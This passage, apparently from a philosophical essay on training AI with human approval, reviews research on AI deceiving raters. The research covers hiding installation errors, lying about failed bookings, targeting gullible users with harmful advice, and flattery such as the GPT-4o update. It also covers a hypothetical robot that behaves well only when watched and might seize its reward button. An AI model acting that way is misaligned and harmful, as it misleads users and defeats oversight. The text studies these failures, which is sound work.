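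A model of several value systems describes disagreement much better than a single reward does, but a single decision still has to be made about whether to put a camera in the old man's room. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making things worse for another. This rules out wasteful choices, such as persuading the old man clumsily. It can't choose among telling the doctor, persuading the old man and leaving him alone, because each of these is some group's favourite.

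A philosopher might say that the camera is good relative to one group's values and bad relative to another's, and that there is nothing more to find. That would keep approval as a standard, but it has drawbacks. If each group's approval makes things good for that group, the two sides aren't contradicting each other when they argue about the camera. The 4% of Americans who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have been mistaken about what was good for Americans, or would have counted as a separate group with its own values. Designers also have to decide how to group people. A daughter who belongs to a religious minority, works as a nurse and lives in Ohio could be grouped in several ways, and each might give her a different set of values.

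### Values that keep changing

Groups also change their minds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study what happens if everybody has a personal assistant that learns their values and also influences them. In the simplest version of their model, a person's values V move towards two things, the values E that suit present conditions and the assistant's record M of what she valued before:

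> change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
>
> change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how quickly the person adapts to new conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If conditions change at a steady speed v, her values eventually lag behind them by

> v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the researchers' default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.04 for someone whose assistant has no influence. At the default influence of 0.1 it doubles to 0.08, and at 0.5 it is 0.24. The assistant holds her back because it follows what she used to value. In simulations, people with strongly influential assistants recovered slowly from a sudden change in conditions, or got stuck. They also kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them. In the model, an assistant that updates its record quickly or has less influence remedies this.

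These results come from equations and simulations rather than observations of people, and they depend on E, the values that suit the circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues measure success by fit with the social environment and say they aren't making ethical claims. In their model, someone who resisted their society's growing cruelty would count as badly adapted. To tell moral progress from decline, a designer needs a standard other than what people value next.

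### Fair procedures

Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, thinks that designers should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, instead of the one true set of values. He argues that even if we were sure we had found the true moral theory, we couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and reason, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reject it.

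Gabriel considers several ways of finding fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. One person may support them because life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering. But Gabriel notes that people agree much more widely about rights against being harmed than about rights to food or health care. He also cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what the principles meant, and few came from Africa or South America.

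Another way is to imagine people choosing principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society, which Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Gabriel suggests these people would want AI to be safe and under human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off most. In the admissions example, this would favour telling pupils about the Pell Grant no matter how few of them were poor. A third way is to vote, which can make principles legitimate as well as reasonable, because people have actually endorsed them.

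Fairness is a value that the original approvals didn't supply, so anyone who gives this reply accepts the critics' third claim. A defender of approval could answer that people approve of fair procedures too, but people disagree about which procedures are fair. Settling that would take another procedure, and Gabriel accepts that voting on principles raises the prospect of a regress. In practice such regresses often end, because nearly everyone accepts some way of deciding. The three groups of relatives might all agree to let the old man's wife choose, even though each thinks there is a right answer and that she may miss it.

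In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourced moral judgements, RLHF, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. They argue that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree with a machine's controversial verdict a good reason to accept it, either as likely to be right or as politically legitimate. This seems true of most training, since a company's raters usually have no special moral expertise, and the people who live with the machine's decisions didn't choose the raters. The objection is weaker where a small community picks its own raters and can replace them, which a care home could manage more easily than a company with users in a hundred countries.

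### Would ideal observers agree?

People disagree partly because they are ignorant, biased or upset, so their approval might vary less under ideal conditions. If everyone converged under those conditions, the critics' second claim would be true of actual approval but false of idealised approval, which is the kind that matters. Firth's and Michael Smith's accounts both depend on some form of convergence, but neither philosopher could prove that it would happen.

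The philosopher Richard Brandt doubted that people who agree on the facts would always approve of the same things, partly because of his fieldwork among the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long. Adults saw nothing wrong in this. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why they felt differently from him, such as that birds don't feel pain, but didn't find one. If anything, the Hopi thought of animals as closer to human beings than most white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups differed in their basic attitudes.

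Firth could answer that neither Brandt nor his informants had imagined the birds' suffering as vividly as an ideal observer would. That may be true, but he could say the same about any disagreement, so it can't be evidence of convergence. Firth's ideal observer also has to be an otherwise normal person, and normal upbringings in different places may produce different feelings. Two people with full information could therefore still react differently to the same facts.

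Lewis's account handles variation in approval better, because it covers only the speaker and people like him. If all of us would value the same things after fully imagining them, those things are values for everyone. If not, there are values for smaller groups, and the account again faces the difficulties about groups.

A machine could at least test whether particular disagreements shrink as people learn more. It might tell all the relatives that the medicine makes the old man sick, let them talk to him, and ask them again a week later. Their dispute was mostly about facts if the three groups now agree, but probably not if each group has become more certain of its view.

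### Do reasoners agree?

Clarke and Price would say that if people approve of different things, this only shows that many of them are wrong. But professional philosophers disagree about ethics too. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020. In their survey, 32% accepted or leaned towards an ethics of duty, 31% towards judging acts by their consequences, and 37% towards an ethics of virtue. About 63% would divert the trolley to save five people, and 13% would not. Only 22% would push a man off a bridge for the same purpose, while 56% would refuse.

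Philosophers' moral judgments, like other people's, can depend on the order in which they consider cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people in varying orders, and the order influenced both groups' verdicts to a similar degree. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This would be surprising if moral truths were as evident to a trained mind as the properties of triangles.

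Clarke admitted that the boundary between right and wrong can be hard to find in difficult cases, but he held that the two still differ, just as red differs from blue even when a painter blends them so gradually that nobody can say where one ends. Similarly, philosophers who disagree about whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others agree that it is wrong to do it for fun. But a sentimentalist can reply that people also tend to approve and disapprove of the same things in clear cases. Both theories therefore work well in the cases where a machine seldom needs help.

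The rationalist has one advantage, which is that her standard doesn't depend on how many people agree. A good argument for letting the old man's refusal stand is good even if only one relative accepts it. In 1958 she could have told the 96% of Americans who didn't approve of interracial marriage that they were wrong, and given them reasons. Someone who made actual approval the standard couldn't have said so until more people changed their minds. Someone who relied on idealised approval could have, provided she was confident about how people would feel under better conditions.

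Even if one side is right, a designer needs a way to find out which, and moral philosophers have nothing like a mathematical proof that would make the losing side give in. If she asked the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed what the robot should do when the old man pushes the cup away, she would get several answers, each with arguments. If she judged the arguments herself, the robot would act on her values, and if she combined the answers, she would have to choose a voting rule.

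## Does a system trained on approval learn what is good or what gets approved?

Suppose the old man's relatives agree on a voting rule, and the care home trains its robot on their combined reactions. Every evening they see a list of residents who have taken their medicine, and they are pleased if his name is on it. One night he hides the pill under his tongue and later throws it away. The relatives will be upset if the robot reports this and pleased if it records only an empty cup. Over several weeks, the robot could also persuade his daughter that missed doses hardly matter, and she would then approve of reports that would once have alarmed her.

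Approval depends on what people see and believe, and a system that acts among them can change both. If the relatives' approval rises, the old man may be getting better care, but the list may also have become less accurate or his daughter easier to please. The robot's training increases approval in whichever way is easiest.

### What the rater doesn't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the people who rate a system see only part of what it does. In the main example, an assistant has to install two programs, and the user sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log then contains nothing about the second program, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried it.

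Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 to her and no attempt is worth 0. A failure she knows about is worth −4, and one she doesn't know about is worth −6, because she won't repair it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, she rates it 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0, or −0.6. She therefore rates the hidden failure −0.6 and the admitted failure −4, although the hidden one is worse for her. If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are as follows.

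| What the assistant does | Average worth to the user | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on her ratings favours hiding errors, the worst of these policies for her. She would rate an admitted error above an empty log only if she thought more than two-thirds of empty logs hid a failure.

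Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a course of events as

> E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

where G is its real value and G_obs is the value people think it has, given what they saw. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it gets better ratings than the best policy and also has a larger average overestimation error. In the example, the average error is 2.7 for hiding errors and 0 for showing them. The definition doesn't mention intentions, so an assistant can meet it without understanding that the user has a false belief.

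A system can also waste effort making sure people don't underrate it, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. They compare it to a PhD student who spends her whole hour with her adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A household assistant might similarly spend the afternoon photographing every corner it had swept. Lang and colleagues prove that if training settles on a policy that isn't the best, and the best policy would have earned less approval, then the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happens completely determines what people see.

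One remedy is to give the learning algorithm information about what the user can see and what she believes when she can't see something. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training with this information found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these to luck. Even with this information, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of ratings can reveal whether the user minds the suppression unless someone shows her more than the log.

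### The update that testers liked

Sycophancy means telling people what they like to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them, and it can happen without a hidden error. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

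OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, so the effect of the thumbs signal can't be separated from the rest.

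A small number of users tried the update before launch and liked it, but some of OpenAI's own testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. It had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for both training and testing, so the test was likely to miss whatever the training had exaggerated.

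User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend after the release, when it concluded that something was wrong. People may enjoy one flattering reply but tire of flattery within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people come to find irritating. It would help less if a chatbot had taken a man's side against his brother for a year, because he may be satisfied the whole time.

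### One user in fifty

Unlike paid raters, who usually tell a model nothing about themselves, users often tell a chatbot a great deal, and those details can reveal how to please them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied where this might lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They trained the model on these individual ratings with KTO, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle.

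| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot as a therapist | Support for something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error, which the user couldn't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Asking whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
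| Asking about politics | Strong agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The failed booking is a more realistic example of the hidden error Lang describes. These conversations lasted one or two turns, so a method such as MONA, which blocks tricks that take several steps, would have had little effect.

Most people in distress don't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with some users who gave thumbs-up to harmful encouragement and others who gave sensible feedback. The descriptions of the first group suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when no user was described as gullible.

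If fifty families owned the household assistant, one lonely grandmother would make up that 2%. The other forty-nine families might approve of the assistant for excellent reasons, but their approval, while sound evidence of how it treated them, wouldn't show how it treated her.

Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language often showed no change in the trained models, and never showed any when only 2% of users were susceptible. Two attempts at prevention had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy conversations, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit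 New York in such bad weather.

Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they chose settings where they expected bad behaviour to earn approval. They call the smoking setting unrealistic. We therefore can't use their experiments to estimate how often chatbots learn bad behaviour from real users' approval. But the experiments do show that a company can't rule this out by establishing that most of its users give sensible feedback.

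### Measuring flattery and its effects

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also measured how much commercial models flatter people, by comparing advice from 11 models with advice from humans. On general questions about personal life, human advisers endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time. The models' average was 47 points higher, if The Decoder is right to read the reported differences as percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models told them they weren't at fault 51% of the time.

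Two experiments tested how such answers affect people. In the more realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people in which a single conversation had an effect.

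The flattering models' responses mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and included less about that person's perspective. A model that discusses only the user's side makes the user less likely to take up Hume's general point of view, so it gets more approval while making that approval less reliable as evidence. Davis's rule about admirable dead people has an advantage here, because the dead cannot be flattered. *SWAY* (2026) summarises similar results for factual beliefs, where models that reinforce people's mistakes make them more confident but no more accurate.

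Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked for a conflict between accuracy and approval by varying the instructions given to one model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and be polite. Two others were told to be supportive, one of them even at the expense of accuracy. A fourth had no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. In another, the model was given each side's account of the same quarrel, and the researchers counted how often it told both parties that they had done nothing wrong.

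| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The four versions did about equally well on neutral questions, so the differences under pressure don't come from a lack of knowledge. Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one version. People found the objective version less satisfying than any of the others and rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. When another 198 people used the versions to improve their emails, the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

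These ratings don't show that people prefer false answers, because accuracy was measured in separate tests and the participants were discussing matters of opinion. They may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement, and the study couldn't separate the two. Tone and agreement may be hard to separate in training too, since *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that models trained to be warm and empathic are more sycophantic. Users also rated the two flattering versions no higher than the version without instructions, which already agreed with their stated views 72 to 80% of the time on questions where 50% would be neutral. Still, training a model on these ratings would move it away from the version that best withstood pressure.

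Naveed and Fain used instructions to produce sycophancy, so their study can't show where it ordinarily comes from. Training on approval may be only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Perez and colleagues' finding that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Models first learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, and Williams and colleagues considered it unclear how much sycophancy comes from this writing and how much from feedback.

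### Did the raters err, or did the theory?

Few people would defend a chatbot that recommends drugs to the gullible, but it is harder to say what went wrong in *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether a program for self-driving cars could learn an ethical theory from human feedback. The program takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and either keeps the car straight or swerves left or right.

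They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. A rulebook gave the "utilitarian" answer to each one, which was to hit the fewest pedestrians. Two people from a college population, neither trained in these theories, then compared pairs of responses and chose the more ethical one. A reward model trained on their choices supplied 70% of the program's reward, and fixed safety rules supplied the rest.

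The trained program agreed with the rulebook in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback, agreement peaked at 90.3%, though a peak may not be comparable with a final test score. The program with human feedback chose what they describe as self-sacrifice in about half the scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded apparent heroism over saving the most lives, and that the program faithfully learned this from them. They also tried a "Kantian" rule of always keeping straight. The program learned this rule perfectly well, but they treat the result only as a check that the training worked.

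The evidence for heroism is thin. Mbrice and colleagues don't report how often the two raters chose sacrifice, and they infer the preference from what the program did. The program never swerved left, although the rulebook required it in half the scenarios. Someone who admired sacrifice, or who hated steering into people, would have no obvious reason to accept swerving right but refuse to swerve left. They write in one caption that the reward model overfit to noise in the preferences, which would explain this pattern better. The rulebook, as they describe it, counts pedestrians but not passengers. A utilitarian would count both, and a rule that ignores passengers should favour sacrificing them, so it is unclear how self-sacrifice conflicted with it.

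But if the raters did prefer sacrifice, a sentimentalist could say that the theory was at fault, because a theory that condemns what people admire has misdescribed morality. Mbrice and colleagues lean this way when they write that such training teaches ethics as people live it. Hume would first ask whether the raters had taken up the general point of view. Sacrifice is easier to admire in someone else, and an earlier study that Mbrice and colleagues cite found that people favour cars that save the most lives until they imagine themselves or their families inside. The raters may also have judged the car as they would a human driver. We admire a driver who steers into a wall to spare a child because he risks his own life, but a self-driving car that does the same risks its passengers' lives.

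A rationalist who accepted utilitarianism would say that the raters erred because a moving gesture distracted them from the number of deaths. But a follower of Clarke needn't accept utilitarianism. He might think that a car owes something to passengers who have trusted it with their lives, in which case the raters and the rulebook could both be wrong. The score of 42.5% can't settle this disagreement, since it counts the rulebook's answers as correct.

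The researchers could learn more by going back to the raters, telling them how many people died in each case, asking them to imagine their own families in the car, and asking for their reasons. If the preference for sacrifice disappeared, Hume and Clarke would agree that it had been a mistake. If it survived, the sentimentalist would have a much better case against the rulebook, and the rationalist would want to know whether the raters' reasons were good.

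### Approval from within

People learn from approval too, yet most of them still behave well when no one is looking. Byrnes tries to explain this by hypothesising an Approval Reward, which operates even when we only imagine someone's reaction. He thinks of the brain as a learner with many built-in rewards, so pain counts against an action and eating when hungry counts in its favour. He conjectures that Approval Reward comes from a circuit around a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus.

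Byrnes also uses imagined approval to explain patience. Byrnes thinks a woman who saves for three months to buy a car is probably not just putting up with discomfort for a later pleasure, but already enjoying the saving because she tells her friends how the plan is going, or imagines telling them.

Byrnes gives the same explanation for much of what people want to want. Lewis's smoker, for example, wishes he had no taste for cigarettes. Byrnes thinks such wishes come largely from what our friends and idols would think of our desires if they could read our minds. They can't, but the reward is in our own brains and responds to our thoughts.

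A reward button works differently. For example, a household robot might be supposed to wipe its wheels at the door, with its owner secretly pressing a button when she notices it doing so. If the effort of wiping takes 1 point off the robot's score and the button adds 3, wiping raises its score on average only when the chance of being noticed is above one in three. A robot that can tell where its owner is will learn to wipe its wheels only when she is in the hall. Byrnes predicts this wish to be noticed and expects a readiness to deceive underneath it. He thinks that if she pressed the button openly, the robot would come to want the button pressed and would eventually try to seize it.

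This depends on the robot being able to tell when it is unobserved. If it can't, it may wipe its wheels everywhere, and nobody will be able to tell whether it learned what is good or what gets approved. But Williams's models learned to tell from a few words of background which users would reward bad advice, so it would be unwise to assume that a robot won't notice when it is unobserved.

An approving observer inside the learner solves the problem of the hidden error. If a woman installing software for her father thinks of suppressing an error message, she imagines what he would think of her for doing it. Keeping the error out of the log doesn't prevent his imagined disapproval, because the father she imagines knows about the plan. She resembles Smith's person who wants to be praiseworthy. Approval Reward also makes people more open to correction. An ordinary goal-directed machine with a goal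 for next week has a reason to make sure it still has that goal tomorrow, whereas people are often glad to change their desires if the people they admire would think better of them for it.

However, it doesn't make the observer any wiser. Byrnes thinks this reward leads nearly everyone to take pride in following norms and to punish those who break them, almost whatever the norms are. In a town that admired cruelty, it would make people proud of being cruel. He also lists seeking status, seeking credit and avoiding blame among its effects, and grants that people still want to impress real listeners as well as imagined ones. A machine with a human-like Approval Reward might therefore show off or claim credit for the mother's cooking.

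The hypothesis is also hard to test because it is so broad. Someone might save for a car because she likes thinking about the car. Unless Byrnes can say how to distinguish this from imagined approval, almost any patient behaviour will seem to support him.

Byrnes strongly doubts that Approval Reward would work in a very capable machine, though he says he has no proof that it couldn't. He expects machines that learn mainly by reinforcement to lack it unless programmers deliberately put it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. The mechanism might also depend on growing up in a human body, at human speed, among people, which a machine wouldn't do. A clever machine might find ways to cheat that aren't open to us, since we can't edit the part of the brain that produces our pride and are fairly bad at fooling everyone we know for long. Even if the mechanism worked, competition might discourage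 companies from using it.

### Does a machine need moral emotions?

Some people would go further than Byrnes and say that nobody should trust a machine's moral reasoning unless the machine has moral emotions, such as guilt, compassion and indignation. Part of the case for this is Hume's argument that reasoning can't supply ends. Sociopaths seem to support his argument. Many know perfectly well what others consider wrong, but Byrnes suggests that their Approval Reward is very weak, along with a related reward for other people's happiness.

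Emotions can also stop a person from acting on a bad argument. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it answered. When the model was about to encourage a susceptible user to do something harmful, the reasoning almost always justified this by appeal to the user's well-being. The written reasoning may not show how the model arrived at its answers, but it rarely led the model to drop a harmful one. A human counsellor who had reasoned her way to recommending heroin would, one hopes, feel horrified before she said it, and the horror would make her go back and look for the mistake.

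The objection is that emotions are too unreliable for this role. Williams and colleagues call what they found "motivated reasoning" because people do the same thing, and people do it with their emotions intact. A mother's love for her son may persuade her that the other boy started the fight. Byrnes calls the circuit behind Approval Reward the "compassion / spite circuit", and spite is also a feeling about other people. A machine with the full set of human emotions might be no more impartial than the people who built it.

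It is also unclear why the machine would have to feel anything. The counsellor's horror is useful because it interrupts her, persists when she has a clever argument, and directs her attention to the person she might hurt. A designer could try to build a check that did these things without feeling, such as one that halted the conversation whenever the advice would endanger the user. A defender of moral emotions can reply that somebody has to specify what counts as danger, while horror also responds to cases nobody has listed. This is a good reason to want a check as flexible as horror, but it doesn't show that the flexibility comes from the feeling. People with strong feelings also miss unfamiliar kinds of harm.

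A requirement to have emotions would be hard to enforce in any case. People approve of an assistant that seems sorry, so training on approval would teach it to apologise movingly whether or not it felt anything. The mother therefore can't learn much from the assistant's apology for throwing away the drawing. She would learn more by leaving another drawing among the junk mail, going out for the afternoon, and checking when she gets home whether the assistant has kept it.
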